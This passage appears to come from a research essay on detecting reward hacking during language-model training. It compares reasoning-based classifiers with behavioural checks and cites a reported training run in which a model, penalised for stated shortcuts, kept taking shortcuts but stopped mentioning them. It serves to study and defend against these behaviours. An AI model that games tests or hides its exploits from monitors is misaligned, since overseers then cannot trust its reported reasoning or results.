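The scores aren't comparable because the tasks and measures differ. The fingerprints illustrate the theorems most clearly. Moya and colleagues' record includes the model's gradients, so the clusters would be identical if the labels were swapped, and only the 32 inspected responses determine which cluster counts as honest. This is much like the semi-verified model, with two candidates and a few checked examples to choose between them. The theorems also explain why a bad judge is so damaging, since nothing else in the method can correct its labels.

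### Clusters based on stated reasoning

Some detectors rely heavily on a model's written reasoning. When Belenky and colleagues removed the agents' reasoning, leaving only commands and their output, their classifier's chance of ranking a hack above a non-hack fell from 94.7% to 62.1%. A network trained without reasoning reached 76.3%, but caught only 23% of hacks at the same false-alarm rate as before. Commands therefore carry some information, but this small network couldn't extract much of it.

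That reliance is risky, because training can change what a model writes without changing what it does. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google cites this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

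If responses had been clustered by their stated approach, the shortcut cluster would have shrunk, and the exploit would have appeared to be going away. But many of the remaining shortcuts would have moved into the honest clusters, because their reasoning no longer mentioned a shortcut. The honest clusters would have looked larger but contained a higher proportion of shortcuts, making one audit per cluster less reliable.

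Checks on behaviour work even when the model's explanation leaves out the exploit. If the hidden answer is replaced with a wrong one, a response that relied on it will be wrong too, however plausible its reasoning. Renaming the trains exposes a list of labels in the same way. For the median task, restoring the original test file before running the tests would make E fail unless its function also worked, while A and B would still pass. Someone has to suspect a loophole before designing any of these checks, so random audits are still needed to find exploits that nobody has thought of.
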